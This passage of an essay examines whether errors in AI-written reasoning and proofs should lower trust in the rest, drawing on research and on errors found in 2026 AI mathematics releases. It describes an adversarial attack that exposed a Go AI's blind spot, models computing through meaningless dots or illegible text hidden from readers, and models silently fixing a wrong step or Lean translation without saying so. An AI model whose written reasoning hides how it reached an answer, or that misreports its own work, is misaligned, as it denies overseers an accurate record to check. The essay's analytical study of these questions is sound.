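But nothing in KataGo's record had revealed the blind spot, because normal opponents almost never create such rings. The record was good evidence mainly about positions like those in it. A mathematician who trusts a model because of its verified proofs has the same problem if step 24 is unlike anything in them. The Go case gives her no reason to think the step is wrong, but it shows that a system can succeed many times and still have a simple flaw that nobody has found.

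The weakness was also hard to remove. Developers trained KataGo on examples of the attack, and it learned to deal with the original version. By 2024 researchers had tried several defences, including repeated rounds of such training and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defence, often with variations on the same encirclement. The first blunder was therefore evidence of a family of errors, though not of general incompetence at Go.

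### Declining to answer

So far, a failure has mostly meant a wrong answer. A system can also fail at an easy task by saying that it doesn't know, which should affect trust very differently.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem about this, which they presented at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. It uses three strict definitions:

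- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

The theorem states that if a system never errs, and people trust it not to, then those people can solve some problems that the system cannot.

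The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Let A be a system that examines computer programs and tries to determine whether they always halt, meaning that they finish running on every input. For each such A, one can write a program G, whose input consists of a program P and a record of A at work. G does the following:

1. It checks whether the record shows A examining P and concluding that P always halts.
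2. If not, G stops.
3. If so, G runs P on the same input that G received, and then gives a different output from P's.

Someone who trusts A can easily prove that G always halts. G could run forever only if P ran forever in the third step. But G reaches that step only when A has concluded that P always halts, and A is never wrong.

A can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, we could give G a record of it doing so, along with a copy of G. G would verify the record, run itself on the same input, and then have to return a different output from its own, which is impossible. A also cannot conclude that G sometimes fails to halt, because that would be false, so it has to decline to answer.

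The result does not show that such failures are common. G is built so that A fails on it, and Panigrahy and Sharan stress that A might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A developer could add the answer for G to a new version of A, but that version would fail on a new G built for it. The person's advantage also depends on her being right to trust A, because her proof that G halts assumes that A makes no mistakes.

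The theorem shows that a system's failure on an easy problem need not count against its other answers. A cannot solve a problem that is simple for people who trust it, yet every answer it gives is true. If A had answered the question about G wrongly, it would no longer be accurate, and nobody could rely on its other answers merely because A had given them.

The same distinction matters for imperfect systems, because a model that declines instead of guessing gets a larger share of its answers right. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the early ones often failed to give a usable answer, though much of this was irrelevant text rather than an admission of ignorance. Later models gave fewer of these non-answers, and GPT-4 gave almost none, but wrong answers replaced many of them. The models also didn't decline more often as questions got harder, or at least not often enough to match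 the rise in their errors.

If the model had written in step 7 that it could not determine the sign, the mathematician would have had to work it out herself, but she would have had little new reason to doubt the steps it claimed to have proved. She might expect it to get stuck again in the harder parts of the proof, but if it said so each time, she could see the gaps even where she could not check the mathematics.

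## Does a mistake in the written reasoning show that the answer was badly reached?

Suppose the wrong sign appears in a model's chain of thought, and the model gives an answer that the mathematician cannot check. She can count the error against the answer only if she assumes that the steps she reads are some of the steps that produced it. That assumption is usually safe for a student's rough working, because the student used each line to get the next. But a language model may have reached its answer in a way the text does not describe, in which case a mistake in the text may not be a mistake in the reasoning.

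When its evidence comes from a chain of thought, the common-cause view depends on the premise that a mistake in the written reasoning shows the answer was badly reached. Researchers can test this premise by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

### Training on the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They used mazes because a program can check every step of a search through one. Each maze came with a trace of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, followed by a correct path. For another model, they shuffled the traces so that every maze came with the trace from a different maze.

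| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |

The traces helped, since the model without them solved only a tenth of the mazes, but they helped just as much when they were about the wrong maze. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, adds that accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and shuffled traces. The paper suggests that the models needed a consistent pattern to imitate, whether or not it meant anything.

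Nobody trains a commercial model on shuffled traces, so models trained on correct traces are closer to the mathematician's case. Valmeekam and colleagues trained such a model on searches of limited length, then tested it on mazes that needed longer searches. The share of its correct paths that followed an invalid trace rose from 12% on mazes of familiar length to 48% on the longest mazes.

These two figures limit the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common invalid traces are before wrong paths as before correct ones. The ratio would be highest if every wrong path followed an invalid trace, and even then it would be only about eight on the familiar mazes and about two on the longest. So on the longest mazes, an invalid trace is at most weak evidence that the path is wrong.

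Further training can weaken the link between valid traces and correct answers. Developers often improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces. One model went from solving 56% of its mazes to 89%, while the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. In another model, however, the traces stayed almost entirely valid.

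The checker was strict and counted a whole trace as invalid if it contained one illegal move. The models were also tiny and trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned an ordinary language model with eight billion parameters, but that model is still far smaller than the systems that write research proofs.

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the written reasoning in large models works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words barely matter as long as they bring back something useful. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, a sign error in the text is a poor guide to what the model then retrieved.

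### Steps that the answer does not depend on

In a large model, some written steps might matter a great deal and others hardly at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The second measurement is there because a step may seem not to matter only because an earlier step contains the same information. The step's score is

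true-thinking score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

A step counts as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that changing it moves the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point. On a competition mathematics benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. For Nemotron, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left most of the accuracy intact, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

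The scores were also very uneven. When a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 worked on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. An error in a randomly chosen step would therefore usually have little effect on the answer, but occasionally a large one. The mathematician can't tell from the wording which kind of step her wrong sign is in. Even a passage presented as a check of earlier work can have almost no effect on the model's answer.

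The same defect can produce both a wrong answer and an error in a written step that didn't influence that answer. The visible error can then be evidence of a hidden one, but the score would miss this because it measures only whether the step influenced the answer.

### Planting an error

This gap affects the best-known experiments on the subject, in which researchers put a mistake into a correct chain of thought and let the model continue. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on arithmetic word problems. They changed a number that the answer depended on, then read the continuations by hand. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it, which they call a faithful recovery. At other times it gave the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the text no longer supported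 the conclusion.

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. In GPT-4, larger errors led to more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while in the other two models they mostly led to more silent corrections. Yee and colleagues take this as evidence that open and silent corrections have different mechanisms.

Newer models still recover from errors without correcting them in writing. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of four open models. In one example, the error carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On grade-school problems, the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, was much more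 likely to correct itself in writing.

A visible error in a chain of thought can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Phan and colleagues also looked at reasoning in which no errors had been planted. On the same set of problems, when a model's own reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time.

The researchers infer that models rarely use their ability to catch errors on their own mistakes. But the difficulty of the problems may also explain the result. The researchers planted errors in problems regardless of whether the model could solve them, and it could solve most of them. A model's own errors occur mainly on problems it finds difficult, so it may recover from them less often because those problems are harder for it.

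Planting an error in a model's written reasoning can show whether visible errors cause wrong answers, but not whether the model's own errors and its wrong answers have a common cause, because the experimenter made the planted error. Silent recovery therefore supports the local-failure view much less than it seems to.

The comparison also has a weakness, because Phan and colleagues judged the reasoning by its conclusion. It isn't surprising that a model whose reasoning concludes "20" usually answers 20. A wrong sign in an intermediate step might be less likely to make the answer wrong. Yee and colleagues also examined a sample of errors their models had made unaided, and found that the models behaved similarly after these errors and after planted ones.

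### Dots instead of words

Models can also compute without writing any reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, in arithmetic where only the last digit counts. The model failed on long lists if it had to answer at once, but solved them perfectly if it could first produce a row of dots. The dots contain no information about the problem, but the network does some calculation at each one, and later calculations can use the results.

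The small model needed special training to use the dots, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them. Some large models now benefit without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to solve small systems of equations without reasoning in words. Adding dots raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Qwen 3 480B, also very large, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

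If a model writes a row of dots before its answer, the absence of mistakes in the dots is not evidence that the answer is right. Some of the words in a normal chain of thought could be serving the same function as the dots, and then neither errors nor correctness in those words would show whether the model reached its answer well.

Brauer and colleagues also read some of the hidden calculation. They translated the network's internal activity at each dot into the words and numbers it most resembled, then asked another language model to pick out the intermediate results. This recovered the right values 82% to 94% of the time. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, both numbers were usually present in the internal activity but their sum was missing, so the researchers had located an error in a step the model never wrote down. The method won't yet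 help with step 24, because these were simple tasks with known intermediate values, and nobody knows the intermediate values of a research proof.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some written reasoning looks like language but makes no sense. The 2025 study *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* includes a chemistry answer whose reasoning contains the phrase "eats SAND the protonation-bids". To find out whether models use such passages, the study cut off chains of thought where they became unreadable and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell, and the study concluded that the unreadable parts were useful to the model.

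A critic objected in an online discussion that cutting the text at the first nonsensical word also removes useful reasoning. Suppose a model adding 43, 29, 86 and 12 writes the correct running totals with a stray word between them. The cut removes every total after the first stray word, so the model does worse even though the stray words did nothing. The critic proposed deleting only the nonsensical words and retraining the model on what remained, and was 90% confident that accuracy would then fall by no more than 3%.

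The author agreed that some useful words were scattered through the nonsense, but still expected a larger drop for text as garbled as OpenAI o3's, because even capable models often cannot tell which words matter. Cutting the text into much smaller pieces, to keep more of the readable material, had given similar results. Neither of them had run the retraining experiment.

The disagreement matters to a reader who finds an error in one of the readable fragments. If the critic is right, the model used those fragments to reach its answer, and the error deserves attention. If the author is right, the reader has checked only part of the reasoning, and that part may not be typical of the rest.

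### When the answer has to pass through the text

The evidence so far mostly supports giving less weight to what the written reasoning says. But it comes largely from problems that a model could solve, or nearly solve, without writing out its reasoning.

Dots let a network do more calculations side by side, but not a long series in which each step needs the result of the one before. The network processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it has to produce output. Pfau and colleagues explain that written reasoning removes this limit because the model can write down a result, read it back in, and continue from there. On a problem that needs such a long series, some of the computation has to go through the text, so an error in the text can carry into later steps.

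Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the effect this predicts. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. When they changed a number, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems and 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. The size of the numerical error made little difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 12% and about 78%.

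The third model Jia and Mu tested, a small one derived from DeepSeek-R1, went wrong much less often than the other two on general-knowledge questions and hard reasoning problems, probably because its training had taught it to check its work. On the grade-school problems it did slightly worse than Gemma. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters. Jia and Mu also measured difficulty by how often the model itself gets such problems right, so a problem that forces a small model to rely on its text may be trivial for GPT-6 Astra. If any finding carries over to more capable models, it is that the text matters more as a model approaches the limit of what it can do.

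There is some evidence for this in larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer partway through its reasoning. They also had another language model read the text up to that point and report whether it indicated an answer.

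On the easier, general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder, graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between their rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so part of its text lagged behind the probe even on the harder questions.

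The maze results seem to point the other way, since valid traces and correct paths coincided less often as the mazes got harder. But those mazes were longer than any the model had trained on, and Valmeekam and colleagues counted how often the two occurred together without testing whether the path depended on the trace. Both findings can be true, because a small model on unfamiliar mazes may write invalid traces and still sometimes find the path, while a model doing long arithmetic can keep its running total only in the written steps.

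A research problem that took a model many pages of reasoning is probably more like the arithmetic than the school problems. If the mathematician has the model's chain of thought for such a problem, she should take a wrong sign in it more seriously than the experiments on school problems suggest, especially if later lines use the result.

### What a clean text is worth

If an error in the written reasoning doesn't count against the answer because the answer doesn't depend on the text, then error-free text doesn't count in the answer's favor either. As an invented example, suppose that one chain of thought in five contains a visible error and that 26% of all answers are wrong. If the answer depends on the text, it might be wrong 90% of the time after an error and 10% of the time after clean text. If it doesn't depend on the text, it is wrong 26% of the time in both cases.

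| Chance that the answer depends on the text | Answer wrong after a visible error | Answer wrong after clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 58% | 18% |
| 10% | 32% | 24% |
| 0% | 26% | 26% |

Further down the table, an error in the text is weaker evidence against the answer, and a text without errors is weaker evidence for it. The table leaves out common causes, such as a difficult problem that separately leads to errors in both the text and the answer. If these were included, the two columns would differ even in the last row.

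Text without visible errors may be even weaker evidence of good reasoning if the reader judges it by how it sounds. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rated their confidence in their reasoning at an average of 4.87 out of 5 when it was correct and 4.55 when it was wrong. A classifier using only surface features of the text could tell a correct chain from an incorrect one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe on the network's internal activity could do so 95% of the time. The surface classifier did not check any mathematics, so a competent reader should do better than it on the steps she can check, but on the others she may have only the sound of the text to go on.

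Readers also miss errors in written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of a model's reasoning about a moral question. When an important step was missing, 39% reported an error, but so did 16% of those whose example had no error. Moral questions are an unusually hard test because people can agree with the verdict and stop reading.

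### A trace is not a proof

Everything above concerns a chain of thought, which the mathematician reads as a clue to how the model got its answer. The steps of a finished proof are instead the reasons for believing the theorem, so thirty correct steps prove it even if the chain of thought behind them was gibberish.

In the maze experiment, the trace is like a chain of thought, and the path is like a proof because anyone can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. After the model learned from shuffled traces, 83% of its paths passed that test, but none of the correct paths came with a valid trace.

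Research on chains of thought therefore offers limited support to someone defending an AI-written proof. When our mathematician doubts step 24 of a finished proof because of an error in step 7, she doesn't need to assume that the text reflects a hidden process. The same model wrote both steps, and she wants to know whether step 24 is correct as written. Even if models often reach good conclusions through bad text, step 24 could still be wrong. Whether errors in one step go with errors in another is still an open question. The local-failure view may be right about it, but its defenders will need evidence about written steps.

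The research does matter for steps that the proof leaves out. If step 24 reads "a routine calculation gives 17/4", the proof contains no reason to believe the number, and the reader is back to guessing from the surrounding text whether the model worked it out properly somewhere else. She can stop guessing only if the model writes out a calculation that she can check.

She also needs to know who wrote the text she is reading. Two human experts produced OpenAI's rewritten summary for the unit distance proof with help from Codex, another OpenAI model. The experts or Codex might have introduced a wrong sign in a document like that, and a page might be free of errors only because they corrected it.

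## What happened when errors were found in AI-written proofs?

In 2026 AI developers published hundreds of finished proofs, and specialists who read some of them found errors. Although nobody planned these cases as experiments, they are closer to our mathematician's position than mazes or school problems are, because the proofs were about questions that few people could judge.

### Ten confident proofs

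Eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof on February 5, made up of ten lemmas, which are minor theorems that lead to a larger result. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* compares them to the small problems one might give a talented graduate student. The organisers kept their solutions encrypted for about a week.

In the organisers' own tests, language models produced a confident proof for each of the ten problems. Two of the proofs were correct, and a proof nearly identical to one of them already existed. Because the models also expressed confidence in the incorrect proofs, their confidence did not show which proofs were correct.

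AI companies did better with their own systems. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the company's estimate after a week of expert feedback. Google DeepMind's paper (2026) on its research agent Aletheia relies on the majority opinion of expert assessors, who disagreed only about problem 8.

| Who ran the models | Proofs judged correct | Problems |
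|---|---|---|
| First Proof organisers | 2 | 9, 10 |
| OpenAI | at least 5 (probably) | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

OpenAI's result is not a clean measurement, because its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. They first thought the proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but changed their minds after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. So when readers find no fatal error in a research proof, even with expert help, that is weaker evidence of its correctness than it seems.

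Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of First Proof's organisers, has said that models make mistakes that no human who knew the words would make. A person who can use a specialised field's vocabulary has usually spent years learning what it means, so readers take it as a sign that the person understands the basics. If Abouzaid is right, readers can't make that assumption about a model. But his remark doesn't give a likelihood ratio, and First Proof doesn't provide one either, because its published verdicts are on whole proofs rather than individual steps.

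First Proof does show how much the initial probability of a hidden error matters. In the earlier two-state example, a visible error had a likelihood ratio of about 4. Finding one would raise an initial probability of 80%, roughly the failure rate in the organisers' own tests, to 94%, and an initial probability of 10% to 31%. If the proof came from one of the models the organisers tried, the mathematician should have distrusted it before she found any error.

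The list of solved problems gives the local-failure view a little support. Aletheia solved problem 2, where OpenAI's model failed, and OpenAI's model probably solved problems 4 and 6, which are not among Aletheia's successes. If the ten problems had the same order of difficulty for both systems, the stronger system would have solved everything the weaker one did. A failure on one problem was therefore a poor guide to which others a system would fail. But with only two systems and ten problems, luck could easily have produced the same pattern.

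### A condition the wrong way round

At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* presented ten results by an internal model, including a new bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. As Willison (2026) noted, the results came with Lean formalisations, and OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without getting a result.

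Chapter 6 concerns games in which a referee puts separate questions to two players who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. It proves that when the players play many copies of any finite game of this kind at once, their chance of winning all of them shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. This is the expected result, but it is hard to prove because the players can coordinate their answers across copies.

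The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chances shrink, though only at a slower, polynomial rate. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the new proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean formalisation, but said that he did not understand it yet. He was disappointed that the text covered routine preliminaries at length and then introduced the crucial idea, deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. Normally, writing like this would make him suspect the author of hiding something.

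This suspicion is reasonable with a human author, because someone with a good new idea usually wants to explain it. But Yuen also says that many ChatGPT proofs read this way. If the model writes like this whether or not the argument holds, the style is almost no evidence either way, and he can ignore it when he judges the mathematics.

An independent audit of the chapter then found and repaired an actual mistake, a reversed condition in one lemma. The lemma is part of greedy conditioning, a standard technique that picks a small set of copies such that, if the players win those, they will very probably win any other copy too. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) gives the following version of the procedure, with the condition the right way round.

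1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Look for a copy that the players would win with probability less than 1 − ε, given that they have won every copy in S. If there is one, add it to S.
3. Repeat until there are no such copies left.

Each addition multiplies the probability of winning everything in S by less than 1 − ε. That probability can never fall below p, the probability of winning all the copies. S can therefore contain at most

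log(1/p) / −log(1 − ε)

copies. If p is one half and ε is 0.1, the limit is six, however many copies there are.

If the condition is reversed, the procedure adds the copies that the players would probably win. Each addition may then barely change the probability, so nothing keeps S small, and the procedure can stop while the copies that the players would probably lose are still outside S. An argument with this error is wrong as stated, but an expert who knows the technique can see what the condition should be, and the correct procedure does prove the lemma. In D'Alessandro's terms, the error is fatal but not substantive, so the proof is not broken.

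The error in the proof also did no harm to later work that used only the lemma's statement. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*, a preprint from mid-August 2026, takes three lemmas from Chapter 6 as given, including the greedy-conditioning lemma, and uses them to prove a much stronger bound. If the players' best chance of winning one copy is 1 − ε, the rate of decay depends on roughly the thirteenth power of ε in OpenAI's bound and on the cube in the new one. The preprint still depends on the other two lemmas, which are much harder.

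This example strongly supports the local-failure view, because the model made an elementary error in the most familiar part of the argument while the difficult part appears to be correct. However, the evidence for the difficult part comes mostly from the Lean proof. Lean would have rejected an invalid inference, so if the formal proof includes this lemma, it must have the condition the right way round or prove the lemma by another route. Either way, the formal proof differs from the chapter in at least one place, so a reader can't assume that the two match in the difficult places.

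### One sign error, three withdrawn papers

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could be flawed.

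OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one updated citation.

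The wrong sign in our mathematician's step 7 was an invented example, and it might have been trivial to fix. The real sign error led to the loss of three papers. The reversed condition in August was just as elementary but did no damage, so how basic an error looks is a poor guide to how much depends on it.

The three withdrawals in a day are evidence of only one error, not of general unreliability. The two dependent papers were withdrawn because they used a construction that did not work, and they would have failed however reliable their author was.

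Counting the three errors separately would exaggerate the case against the model. Suppose a reader initially expects 5% of manuscripts to contain an error (a = 1 and b = 19, as before) and then examines twenty, including these three. If she counts three errors in twenty manuscripts, her estimate doubles to 10%. If she counts the three manuscripts as one argument, she has one error in eighteen arguments, and her estimate stays at about 5%.

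Some of the fourteen revisions are better evidence of shared unreliability, because they repaired proofs in other manuscripts. But we would need to know how those faults were distributed, since several in one family might again have a single origin.

### Why 17 of 722 is not an error rate

Three manuscripts were withdrawn and fourteen were revised, for a total of seventeen, or about 2.4% of the release. This does not show that the model's proofs are 97.6% reliable.

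Within a day, people had found something to change in seventeen of the 722 manuscripts. Seventeen would be 17% of the manuscripts examined if people had carefully examined only 100 by then, and just under 6% if they had examined 300. Faulty manuscripts that nobody had examined are included in the 722 but not in the seventeen, so seventeen is a minimum for the number that needed changes. It isn't a minimum for the number of false theorems, since one of the changes only updated a citation.

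Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. The other manuscripts have at least passed some kind of review if the audit covered all of them, but most may not have had a careful reader if outsiders came across the error while browsing.

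Even a complete count of errors would cover only the manuscripts OpenAI chose to release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the findings.

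Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. He expects most of the released results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the collection. He neither dismisses the collection nor trusts any particular unverified proof in it, which is roughly how someone who believes in local failure would respond to the sign error.

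Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, and that he thinks mathematicians will need time to accept the results. One in seven is well below the overall 42%, though chance could easily explain the gap in such a small sample. Still, a specialist cannot tell from the overall percentage how many of the results he cares about have been formalised.

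Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts, and he suspects that people will find more. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. By late November there were also reports that some of the corrected papers had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, though, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Poor writing leaves readers with fewer steps they can judge, which makes any error harder to find, though it does not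 make a theorem false.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked explanation

The best-known AI proof of the autumn had a Lean proof from the start. On September 8 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that solutions of the equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the work took about 88 hours, plus another 17 for formalisation and verification. OpenAI released a long paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a repository of Lean code, which it described as formalisations of the results in the paper.

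Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not match. They first explain, with a small example, how this can happen. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They deliberately wrote a wrong proof, factorising the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserting that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the wrong proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation could have concluded that the written proof was sound.

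This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and the code does not have to follow the original argument to be accepted. If the original argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by departing from it.

One of the Navier–Stokes mismatches is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using the derivatives of the function it is calculated from. The paper's bound uses m + 4 of those derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The paper's version seems to be right here, though Lean checked a slightly different calculation. One of the four extra derivatives compensates for a division that makes high frequencies larger. The other three make the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, and in two dimensions the sum of such terms is finite.

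The paper and the Lean proof differ more in the other example. To show that two solutions are the same, both bound a quantity involving pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The two proofs use different inequalities, and neither bound follows directly from the other.

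Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help find the discrepancies, and told it in the prompt that they suspected one. Such a leading prompt could produce false alarms, but they checked the two examples by hand and printed the relevant formulas and code. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose can be arbitrarily hard. That claim is about the worst case, and their paper shows that patient people can compare two particular passages.

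They are careful not to say that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, there is good reason to believe the theorem, but the Lean check does not cover the 120-odd pages that people are trying to learn from, even though it seems to.

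This makes it harder to settle the dispute with Lean. Suppose our mathematician finds the sign error in step 7, and the model then produces a Lean proof of the theorem. That proof would not show that the error was local and the ten uncheckable steps were fine, because the model may have found a mistake in step 24 and replaced it without saying so, just as it replaced the wrong factorisation. Anyone who takes a successful formalisation as proof that the written steps were correct will therefore overestimate how many were, and how much support there is for the local-failure view.

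### No legible steps at all

On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, and its members said they would like to be convinced it is correct before they release it. The proof was still secret in early November.

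Neither camp's argument applies here, because outsiders have seen neither a sign error nor a clean page. They should still base their probability that the proof is wrong on the model's record. That record includes both the Navier–Stokes theorem and the three withdrawn manuscripts, and it is unclear which of them is the better comparison for a proof of this length. Once the committee reaches a verdict, outsiders will have some evidence in the form of testimony.

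### What a Lean check settles

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an even longer proof. He said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, and said he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out. So far there is no proof that a person could read.

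A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every inference against basic logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Shared errors are much less of a worry here than when one copy of a language model reviews another, because the checkers have different code and do not work like the model that wrote the proof. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran several such checkers on the Riemann proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

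In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge describes the code as "full of garbage obviously", though it compiles, and suspects that much of it is unnecessary. If only people had read the proof, that would be a reason to fear mistakes elsewhere. Here it hardly matters, because the kernel checked every line equally strictly.

But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises the claim that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, and accidentally types "≥" in place of "=". The statement is now that some two primes add up to at least n, which is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, a person still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem.

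For the Riemann Hypothesis, the two organisations certified the statement as well as the proof. Certifying the statement was feasible because people only have to read it and the definitions it uses, not the 17 million lines that follow. A formal proof can also depend on something outside the file. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted another Navier–Stokes paper, whose proof depends on a numerical certificate that was still to come, according to its repository.

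If Lean accepts a proof of our mathematician's theorem, and she has confirmed that the formal statement matches her theorem, the sign error in step 7 is no longer a reason to doubt the theorem. It may still be a reason to doubt step 24 as written, because the proof Lean checked may not contain that step.

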